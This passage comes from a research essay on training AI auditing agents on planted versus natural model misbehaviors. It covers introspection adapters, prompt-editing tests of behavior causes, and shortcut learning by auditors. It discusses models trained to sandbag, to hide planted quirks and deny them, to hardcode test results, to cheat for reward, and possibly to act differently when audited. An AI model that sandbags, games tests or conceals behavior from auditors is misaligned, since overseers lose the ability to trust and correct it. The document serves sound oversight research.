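The cause of these models' behavior is better understood than in natural cases, and there is a control to compare them with. Testers can also train new ones and keep them unpublished. The models resemble real accidents more closely than planted cases do, because nobody showed them examples of framing a colleague.

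They are also less convenient than planted cases, since testers cannot choose which behavior appears or how strong it is. They are less realistic than natural cases because the testers built the flaws into the tasks and told the models about them. The models trained first on synthetic documents might also carry the same traces of narrow training that make many planted models easy to audit.

Golechha and colleagues released their checkpoints, so testers can already use them. Each checkpoint needs its own answer key, since even two runs of the same recipe can differ as much as the Olmo 7B copies did. But such runs are still related cases, and testers who want more independent ones will have to vary the tasks and flaws as well as the random seed.

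## What has training on artificial, real or mixed cases taught detectors so far?

No published study appears to have trained an auditing agent on planted cases and tested it on natural ones, or trained one on both. The closest evidence comes from language models trained to report on behavior and from programs trained to find software bugs. The software research compares artificial and real cases more directly. In one experiment, a detector that was nearly perfect on inserted bugs missed more than half of the real ones.

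### Training a model's copies to describe themselves

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of planted models as training data for a tool that gets a model to report what it has learned. They built it in four steps:

1. They made many copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained a different known behavior into each. One copy added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another downplayed fire risks.
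2. They paired general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, with a first-person description of that copy's behavior.
3. They added one more small set of weights, the introspection adapter, and trained it on all the copies together so that each copy would give its own description.
4. They applied the adapter to copies they had held back, and a judge model rated the resulting descriptions from 1 to 10. A round of DPO then taught the adapter to prefer descriptions rated 7 or higher over ones rated at least two points lower.

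During the third step, the weights of copy number *i* are

*M* + Δ*ᵢ* + *A*

Here *M* is the original model, Δ*ᵢ* is the change that planted the behavior, and *A* is the adapter, the only part that training adjusts. The same *A* has to produce a different description in every copy, so it can succeed only by using what Δ*ᵢ* changed.

The researchers made 682 copies in eight categories and used six of the categories for their main adapter. They also tried to remove shortcuts, for example by including prompts with the wrong trigger and ordinary answers, and by deleting sentences in which a copy stated the rule it was following.

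AuditBench was a demanding test because its models had learned other behaviors by other methods, and had also been trained not to admit to them. AuditBench's agent found the planted behavior in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter correctly described the behavior at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter's lead over other tools is less certain than it appears from these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their best tool, and the later method that searches for leaked training text reached 73%. The adapter also works only on models derived from the Llama model it was trained on. To train one for Qwen3, an auditor would first have to plant behaviors in a new set of Qwen3 copies.

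### More kinds of behavior, up to a point

Shenoy and colleagues tested how the variety of behaviors in the training data affected adapters for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The share of answers that correctly described new behaviors of the kinds used in training rose from 20.5% with one category of behavior in the training data to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

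Adding more behaviors of the same kind mattered less. Adapters for the 70B model did as well on AuditBench when trained on only 40% of the models in each category as when trained on all of them.

The choice of categories may matter too. Including harmless role-plays, such as a safety-focused medical expert, lowered the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that these examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behavior. They compared adapters trained on seven of the eight categories, and only one of those combinations omits the harmless role-plays, so chance may explain part of the gap. If their explanation is right, the adapter learns which kinds of behavior are likely as well as how to describe them. A bias toward reporting harm helps on AuditBench, where every behavior is meant to be concerning, but it could make the adapter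 falsely report harmful behavior in an ordinary model.

### False reports and behavior that was already there

The adapter often attributes behaviors from its training data to models that don't have them. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from those models included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which have no such planted behavior. A single claim of sandbagging therefore only about doubles the odds that the model was trained to sandbag.

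False reports barely affect AuditBench scores, because the scoring doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the share of answers describing the true behavior doesn't account for false reports either.

All the models they tested had planted behaviors. The experiment most relevant to natural cases tested whether an adapter could report a behavior already present in the original model. The researchers started with an AuditBench model, planted other behaviors in copies of it, and trained an adapter to report only those planted behaviors. They then applied the adapter to the original AuditBench model. They did this once for Contextual Optimism and once for hardcoding test results.

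The adapters described these older behaviors in 8% and 10% of answers, but in 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviors after training the adapter. Without an adapter, the rate was zero. An auditor of a released model would face the harder case, because a behavior such as Qwen3's censorship would be present in every copy used for training. False reports were most common when the researchers applied an adapter to its starting model.

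One result concerns a behavior that nobody trained directly. With the adapter, a copy of the model from Anthropic's original auditing game admitted to exploiting 16 of the 52 reward-model errors, including one it had learned to exploit by generalization. The copy never said it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer that from the errors it listed.

### Training on behavior found in ordinary conversations

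In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on behavior that nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most from real chatbot conversations, and flags unexpected behavior. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

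The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behavior. The answer was yes if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 questions about itself, drawn from investigations by Claude Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 questions drawn from its own investigations of itself.

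They then tested both models on a task that was not in the training data. The models had answered questions whose prompts contained a hint, such as the user's opinion or a remark about what a professor believes. Each model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer. The table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from the published rates of true and false "yes" answers. Guessing would score 50%. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but was not trained on them.

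| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hint in a test question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint in a test question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in all four cases, but Opus still did better in three. Both models also improved on new CHIVE questions, including some based on Petri's simulated conversations, where they roughly matched Opus.

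The result was weaker when the models had to explain behavior in their own words. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on 21,780 and 33,922 written explanations from the same investigations. On the hint test, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to the hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new CHIVE cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident but often wrong about the effect.

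Auditing agents write open-ended reports, so this second result is more relevant to them. The quality of the training targets may explain part of the difference. Each yes-or-no label came from running the edited prompt, but an agent wrote the explanations, and the researchers believe many are partly incorrect.

More encouragingly for auditors, another model could learn the same skill. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical questions about Qwen, then trained both on questions about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it. If that holds more widely, an outside agent could learn from records of natural behavior without sharing the target's weights.

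They also found that tools that had helped on planted models did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits on Gemma-3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 when it only read the conversation, 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, and 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk tends to show up in activations as an idea unrelated to the prompt. In their natural cases, something in the prompt caused the behavior, so the tool had to reveal that causal link. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed a behavior. However, the tasks also differ, since the goal in AuditBench is to find an unknown behavior and the goal in CHIVE is to find the cause of a known one.

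### A mixture of artificial traits and ordinary behavior

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of mixed training. It describes an "observer", an extra role added to Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role did or will do. The observer's initial training used 44,900 examples, divided about equally between two kinds:

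- **Artificial traits:** hidden instructions gave the assistant a trait, such as a persona or a tendency to mislead. The observer saw the assistant's answer without the instructions and had to answer a question about it.
- **Ordinary behavior:** the observer saw only a user's message and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. The right answer came from five replies that the unmodified assistant had actually given.

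The researchers then tested the observer on kinds of misbehavior it had not trained on, including changing a moral judgment to agree with the user, cheating on programming tasks, and falsely claiming to have run code. Nobody had planted these behaviors in Qwen, although the researchers chose prompts that would bring them out.

| Training data | Average AUROC on the five tests |
|---|---|
| None; asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
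| Ordinary behavior only | 0.878 |
| Artificial traits only | 0.890 |
| An equal mix of both | 0.907 |

Training on artificial traits alone therefore helped considerably with natural misbehavior. Mixing added only a small further gain, and the paper gives the mixture's score as 0.904 in one place. One of the five tests has only 40 items, so chance could easily move its score by 0.05 and the average by 0.01.

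The observer's task is much easier than an audit because the observer receives a particular answer and a question about it, while an auditing agent has to work out which conversation to start. The artificial traits came from instructions, and the researchers did not test the observer on models with behaviors planted by fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether the observer needed to share the assistant's weights. Two larger outside models trained on the same examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which seems to contradict the finding by Karvonen and colleagues. But GLM-5.3, also an outside model, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations without that training, so the two trained models may have been poor at the task.

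*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives related advice for tools that answer questions about activations. It recommends taking at least 10% of the training data at every stage from other tasks, although the researchers had at first expected narrow training to improve these tools. It also suggests broad training followed by a shorter specialized stage, which resembles a method already tested on software bugs.

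### Inserted bugs first, real bugs second

Programs that learn to detect bugs need many examples of faulty code, which researchers usually create by inserting bugs into correct code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) measured how well detectors trained this way find real bugs, including variable misuse, in which a programmer uses the wrong variable.

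One bug detector was almost perfect on new inserted bugs. On real bugs from GitHub, its precision (the share of warnings that are correct) fell by 7%, and its recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56%. When the test also included a large amount of correct code, as a detector would encounter in practice, precision fell to 3%.

The last drop is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a detector catches 40% of buggy functions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If half of the functions are buggy, its precision is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. He and colleagues' real test set had about 183 correct functions for every buggy one, which would reduce the same detector's precision to

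0.40 / (0.40 + 183 × 0.05) ≈ 4%

To fix this, they trained the detector in two phases. For variable misuse, the first phase used 147,409 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of correct ones. The second used only 626 functions with real bugs, along with 118,888 correct ones. The first phase teaches the detector which features to look for, and the second adapts it to the bugs programmers make and to how rare those bugs are.

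Because so many of the functions were correct, the detector could reduce its errors by calling everything correct. The researchers therefore multiplied the usual penalty for each example by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the detector gives to the right answer. An easy example with *p* = 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual penalty, while one with *p* = 0.5 counts for 25%.

He et al. report that leaving out either training phase, or merging the two, produced worse detectors. Real cases therefore helped even when inserted ones outnumbered them by more than 200 to 1, and their timing in training also mattered.

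### Bugs introduced on purpose and by accident

Artificial bugs can be unintentional. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to create bugs. They either told it to introduce a subtle bug, or asked it to add a feature without breaking anything and kept the result whenever an existing test failed.

They then trained Qwen3-32B to fix bugs, starting with 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from two existing collections. Next, they trained separate versions of the model on about 1,200 further repairs, using a different source for each version, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub. The scores are averages of three runs.

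| Source of the extra repairs | Bugs Claude Sonnet 4 could fix | Average files changed by the bug | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.9% |
| Human edits, reversed | 63.5% | 2.6 | 50.7% |
| Existing collection of inserted bugs | 65.9% | 1.2 | 50.5% |
| Bugs the agent introduced on purpose | 54.6% | 1.3 | 49.9% |
| Bugs the agent introduced by accident | 41.4% | 4.2 | 51.9% |

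Training on the accidental bugs helped most and training on the deliberate ones did not help at all, but the largest gain was only about 10 problems out of 500. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, did not improve with the same training; its score went from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised the scores slightly, to 52.4% for the larger model and 42.2% for the smaller.

Sonwane and colleagues attribute the benefit to realism, because the accidental bugs had a mix of types similar to that of human-made bugs. They were less realistic in size, changing an average of 4.2 files, compared with 1.2 for the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The accidental bugs were also the hardest to fix, which may have made them more instructive. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the deliberate bugs were harder to fix than the reversed human edits and helped less.

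The deliberate bugs were also less varied, largely because of the instructions. These suggested several kinds of bug, such as two parts of a program unintentionally sharing data, and most of the bugs written were of those kinds. People who plant behaviors in language models could limit their collections in the same way, by choosing only behaviors they have already thought of.

Training on every source except the deliberate bugs gave the best scores, 54.6% for the larger model and 45.3% for the smaller. These models were trained on about 9,000 repairs instead of 7,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of mixing sources from the benefit of more data.

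### What should carry over to auditing

The result most applicable to auditing agents is that a bug detector scored higher on inserted bugs than on real ones because it had learned to recognize the researchers' method of making bugs. Models with planted behaviors can carry equally recognizable traces of how they were made. An auditing agent's score on planted cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on natural ones until someone has tested it on both.

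The effect of rarity should carry over too. Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so an agent trained only on such models would never learn that it is sometimes right to report finding nothing unusual. The introspection adapter's false reports suggest that this is already a problem, although their exact cause is unknown.

The comparison of accidental and deliberate bugs in *BugPilot* gives some support to training detectors on side effects, such as the misbehavior that Golechha and colleagues produced by rewarding models for cheating. This support is tentative because the gain was small and depended on model size.

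The benefit of adding a few real cases is harder to transfer to auditing agents. The 626 real bugs were all of one narrow type and came from 339 software projects, so the detector could learn a common pattern. Documented natural behaviors are fewer and much more varied. An agent trained on ten cases as different as censorship and distress over puzzles might memorize ten separate facts and recite them instead of learning a common pattern.

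The causes of software bugs are also easier to verify. When a programmer fixes a bug, the change shows where the fault was, and a test that failed before and passes afterwards confirms the repair. Outsiders seldom have comparable evidence for a language model. Soligo and colleagues came close with Gemma, whose distress they almost eliminated through further training, but this did not show which of Google's data had caused it.

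Editing the prompt, as CHIVE does, is the nearest substitute that works at scale. Renaming two inputs almost eliminated Gemma's error about the random-number function, which confirms the trigger much as a passing test confirms a bug fix. But editing the prompt leaves the model unchanged, and it works only after someone has noticed the behavior. Unlike a software bug, a language model may also behave differently if it detects an audit.

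## How would a mix of planted and natural cases change what an auditing agent learns?

Adding natural cases to an agent's training would reward investigation more, but it could also teach the agent a second shortcut. Besides looking for traces of fine-tuning in planted cases, the agent can recall what people have written about the model when a natural case has been published. Without direct experiments, we have to base predictions on how reinforcement learning works and on results from other fields.

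### When a shortcut pays

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts each task several times, and training makes the approaches that scored above average more likely. If the score depends only on the final report, reading traces earns the same reward as patiently questioning the target whenever both reach the right answer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, a common training method of this kind. In that model, when several approaches give correct answers, training converges on the one that was most common at the start. By the same logic, an agent that already leans toward a shortcut would keep using it wherever it works.

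Usually neither approach works every time, and the success rates matter. The rates in this example are invented:

| Strategy | Success on planted cases | Success on natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| Look for traces of fine-tuning | 90% | 10% |
| General investigation | 60% | 50% |

If *s* is the share of natural cases in training, the average success rates are

shortcut: 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 0.9 − 0.8*s*

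investigation: 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.6 − 0.1*s*

The shortcut and investigation earn equal reward when the share of natural cases is *s* = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Below that share, the shortcut earns more, even though investigation works five times as often on natural cases.

The 90% figure is plausible for some planted models. Using plain-text completion and a helper model, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. It would be a shortcut for an agent to expect the target to recite a description of its own behavior, but not to use plain-text completion, which also worked on censored Chinese models.

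A model can keep using a shortcut even when it has no advantage on the common cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, where "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until mazes with the cheese elsewhere made up about 10% of the total, although by the calculation above even a few should have favored going to the cheese. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training finds only an approximately optimal strategy, and rare failures lower the average reward too little to change it.

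The researchers lowered the threshold by replaying the mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. This is hard to copy in auditing, because it requires a good estimate of the best possible score and a reliable reward on the rare cases. An agent might do badly on a natural case because its shortcut failed or because the answer key is wrong, and the method would replay the case either way.

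### When the agent can tell the cases apart

An agent that recognizes planted cases can read traces on those and investigate the rest. With the same invented rates, its average success is

0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.9 − 0.4*s*

Sorting the targets beats both other strategies at every mix, so raising the share of natural cases never removes the shortcut's advantage. The agent doesn't need to be good at sorting, because in an even mix, sorting beats investigating everything if it classifies more than about 57% of targets correctly.

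If the agent learned to recognize planted cases and investigated only released models, the planted cases would teach it nothing about investigating, and it would have to learn that from the few natural ones. It might also mistake a released model for a planted one, for example if the developer had added a behavior in a short final stage of training.

If the natural cases are published, the agent may not learn to investigate at all. Suppose that recalling the literature succeeds on 80% of them, which is another invented figure. An agent that reads traces on planted cases and recalls the literature on natural ones then has an average success rate of 0.9 − 0.1*s*, which is 30 percentage points higher than investigation achieves, whatever the share of natural cases. Neither shortcut would help with an unpublished behavior of a released model.

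Robots trained on a mix of simulated and real data learn to tell the two apart. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into place by imitating demonstrations. Simple classifiers that read the final layer of four trained networks could identify whether the robot was in simulation or reality with 74% to 93% accuracy. In further tests with two simulators, making the two look identical helped performance if their physics matched but hurt it if their physics differed, because the robot could no longer tell which movements to use. By analogy, an auditing agent has more reason to distinguish planted from natural cases if they reward different methods.

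Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, tested how much the mixing ratio matters. They trained a small network on about 3,000 examples from one source and 30 from another, varying both the ratio and how similarly the network represented the two sources. Similarity explained about 50% of the variation in error, and the ratio only about 20%. Changing the ratio made almost no difference when the representations were completely separate or completely overlapping. The network did best when they were similar enough for it to apply what it learned from one source to the other, but still distinguishable. The task was artificial, but the result supports the view that choosing the right ratio is not enough.

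### Testing whether the agent can tell

Testers should first remove obvious clues to whether a case is planted or natural. AuditBench's main targets are all Llama models told that they are PRISM-4, while most documented natural cases are Qwen, DeepSeek or Gemma models, so an agent could tell the two sets apart by name. Both sets should therefore cover the same model families and use the same standing instructions.

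The easiest way to test whether the agent can tell planted cases from natural ones is to ask it, after it audits an unfamiliar target, how likely it is that someone planted the behavior. Accurate estimates would show that it can, but inaccurate ones wouldn't show that it treats the cases alike, because it may still be acting on a difference that it doesn't report.

Testers can also train a classifier on the agent's own messages and tool calls, with the target's replies removed. If the classifier can identify planted cases, the agent is treating them differently, although it may be responding to the kind of behavior rather than its origin. If the agent's weights are available, a second classifier could read its activations, as Wei and colleagues did with their robots. This would show what information the agent has, but not whether the agent uses that information.

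The most informative test changes the clue and keeps the behavior the same. For example, testers could tell a natural target that it is PRISM-4, or briefly fine-tune it on unrelated documents so that it carries traces of narrow training. They would then check that the behavior still occurs at the same rate. If the agent starts looking for traces and misses a behavior it found before, its strategy depends on the clue.

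### Four training designs

The entries in this table are inferences, except where the text below gives evidence.

| Design | What it would probably teach | Effect of errors in natural answer keys | How fast natural cases wear out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on planted cases, test on natural ones | Whatever works on planted cases, including reading traces | They distort the test score but not the agent | Slowly, unless testers keep using the scores to choose between agents |
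| Planted cases first, natural ones later | General auditing skills, then either adjustment to natural cases or memorized answers | They enter the reward at the end, when no later training can correct them | Fastest, because the second stage uses only natural cases |
| Both together, with weights | Investigation if shortcuts fail often enough and the agent can't sort the cases; otherwise a separate strategy for each | They grow with the weight on natural cases | In proportion to the weight |
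| Intermediate cases as a bridge | Methods that work without obvious traces | None in training if natural cases are kept for testing, but the bridge cases need accurate keys too | As slowly as in the first design |

Even if an agent is never trained on the natural cases, its score on them can be inflated if testers use those cases to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose testers compare 20 versions on ten natural cases, and each version's true success rate is 50%. If the results are independent, the highest score will be about 79% on average. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviors, and included those 12 models in their published averages. With natural cases, it would be safer to choose between agents on one set of behaviors and report results on another.

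Evidence is mixed on whether to train on planted and natural cases together or in sequence. Wei and colleagues got better results from mixing simulated and real demonstrations than from training on simulation first and then reality. With 50 real demonstrations alone, their robot succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and the best mixture raised this to 19. With only 10 real demonstrations, mixing raised it from 2 to 14. Even a tiny share of real data was much better than none. But those demonstrations all showed one task, whereas ten natural behaviors may have little in common. In contrast, the bug detectors studied by He and colleagues did best when training on real bugs came second.

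A compromise is to start with planted cases and keep some of them in the second stage. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that language models forgot less of their earlier training when researchers mixed in some of the old data or introduced the new data early.

Repetition is a problem for any design that trains on natural cases. The language models in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* could see the same data about 64 times before they began to overfit. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that moderate reuse worked well but 100 repetitions caused clear overfitting. If an auditing agent trains on 10,000 targets, counting repeats, and 43% are natural, each natural behavior would come up 430 times if there were ten of them and 43 times if there were a hundred. Auditing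 agents may overfit after fewer repetitions than these models did, because "this model censors questions about Tiananmen" is much easier to memorize than the solution to a mathematics problem.

The bridge design is meant to make the shortcut fail on planted cases too. If reading traces succeeded on only 50% of planted cases instead of 90%, general investigation would be the better strategy at every mix in the invented example. The best candidates so far are behaviors mixed into a model's original post-training data and behaviors distilled from another model. Szablewski and colleagues found that distillation can hide a quirk at least as well and takes far less computing power.

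A quirk that today's tools can't read may still leave a trace that an agent could learn to recognize after thousands of audits. Testers should therefore make bridge cases in several ways and keep at least one of those methods out of training. The side effects of rewarding a model for cheating could provide another kind of bridge case.

### Random and repeated errors in the key

An agent can learn from an imperfect grader if the mistakes are random. In the model by Rad and colleagues, the outcome depends on

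*J* = (share of correct answers rewarded) − (share of wrong answers rewarded)

If *J* is positive, the agent improves, though more slowly as *J* gets smaller. If *J* is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, the agent gets worse. The same pattern appeared in an experiment that added random grading errors while training a small Qwen model to write Python.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports small losses from moderate errors. The peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the grader rejected 5% of correct answers and accepted 5% of incorrect ones. It fell to 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and to 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the grade random. Almost every setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings mean little.

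Errors in the key for a natural case are different because they repeat. If a real behavior is missing from the key, the grader rejects every report of it. *J* can't be positive for that behavior, even if the key is accurate overall. Training on the case more often would only reinforce the agent's tendency not to report the behavior.

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied errors of this kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They checked 600 database questions with human-written answers and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In mathematics, methods designed to compensate for unreliable rewards did no better than ordinary GRPO. Some of those methods assume that errors are random and occur at a known rate.

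The mathematics experiment also shows how a wrong answer key can reinforce mistakes a model already makes. The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, yet it performed worse on the tests. An auditing agent could have the same problem if a key contained a popular but unsupported claim, such as that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next secretly sends data to China. The agent might already repeat the claim because of news coverage, and it would then earn a high reward without learning to audit.

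### Models with nothing planted

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so an auditing agent's training also needs controls that have none. Controls can also expose a faulty test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that were deliberately underperforming. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms.

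Using an ordinary released model as a clean control is risky because such a model has behaviors of its own. For example, Qwen3-14B, the starting point for AuditBench's smaller models, is probably censored like related models. If testers treated it as clean, an agent that reported the censorship would lose points for a finding that earns points elsewhere in the training.

Suppose 10 natural cases and 20 supposedly clean controls all have the same behavior. The agent gains a point for reporting it in a natural case and loses a point for reporting it in a control. If the agent can't tell the two groups apart, it loses a third of a point per report on average, so it learns to leave out a true finding. If it can tell them apart, it learns to report the behavior only where the testers expect it. Either way, the controls would discourage the agent from finding the behavior that the natural cases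 are meant to teach it to find.

A safer control is to give the agent two copies of the same weights and ask how the two models differ. Any difference it reports is then false, whatever behaviors the model has. The same question works for planted cases if the agent gets the model with the planted behavior and the original model, but released models rarely have a suitable original.

Testers could also fine-tune a model on ordinary data with the method they use for planting. The resulting model would carry traces of fine-tuning but no planted behavior, so an agent that treated every trace as evidence of planting would lose points. This control may still behave differently from the original model, since training on everyday chat data made Qwen3 models more truthful about censored topics. Testers would need to compare the two models before scoring agents on the control.

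For any other ordinary model, the grader should test each report against the target and penalize only reports that fail that test. A report of "nothing found" should earn no reward on such a model, because nobody knows whether it is true.

### An experiment to measure the effect

An experiment could start with one agent and train separate copies under these conditions:

1. planted cases only
2. planted cases with 10% natural ones
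3. planted cases with 50% natural ones
4. planted cases first, then the same number of natural ones as in condition 3
5. half ordinary planted cases and half bridge cases
6. the same as condition 3, but with planted imitations of the natural behaviors

All the copies would train on the same total number of audits. Testers would repeat each condition with at least three random seeds and would also test the original agent.

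The last condition is needed because natural cases add new kinds of behavior and also have a different origin. Suppose planted imitations, such as an uncensored model trained to copy Qwen3's false answers, helped as much as the natural cases. Then the benefit would come from the variety of behaviors, and testers could get more of it by planting more kinds of behavior.

The main test would use unpublished natural behaviors that were absent from training and found through several search methods. Some targets should come from model families the agent never saw in training. A second test would use new planted cases, some with readable traces and some without.

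Every trained copy would also take the test without access to the targets, because training on natural cases can teach an agent which behaviors are common in released models. The original agent's no-access score would not reflect that knowledge. A mix that raises the scores with and without access equally has improved the agent's guesses, while one that raises only the score with access has made the agent better at investigating. An agent that improves on natural cases but still fails on planted ones without traces has probably learned a separate strategy for each kind.

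The number of test cases needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the agent trained only on planted cases succeeds on 40% of the unseen natural ones, each agent audits every case once, and the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, testers would need about 20 independent behaviors if training on the mix raises success to 70%, about 47 if success rises to 60%, and about 190 if it rises to 50%. These figures cover one comparison chosen in advance, such as condition 1 against condition 3, and don't account for variation between training runs.

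About ten behaviors have been documented individually, which is too few to detect even the largest of these effects, and they are unsuitable for the main test because they have been published. Automated searches like the one behind *WeirdChat* could find enough behaviors, if the researchers kept some of their findings private until the experiment ended.
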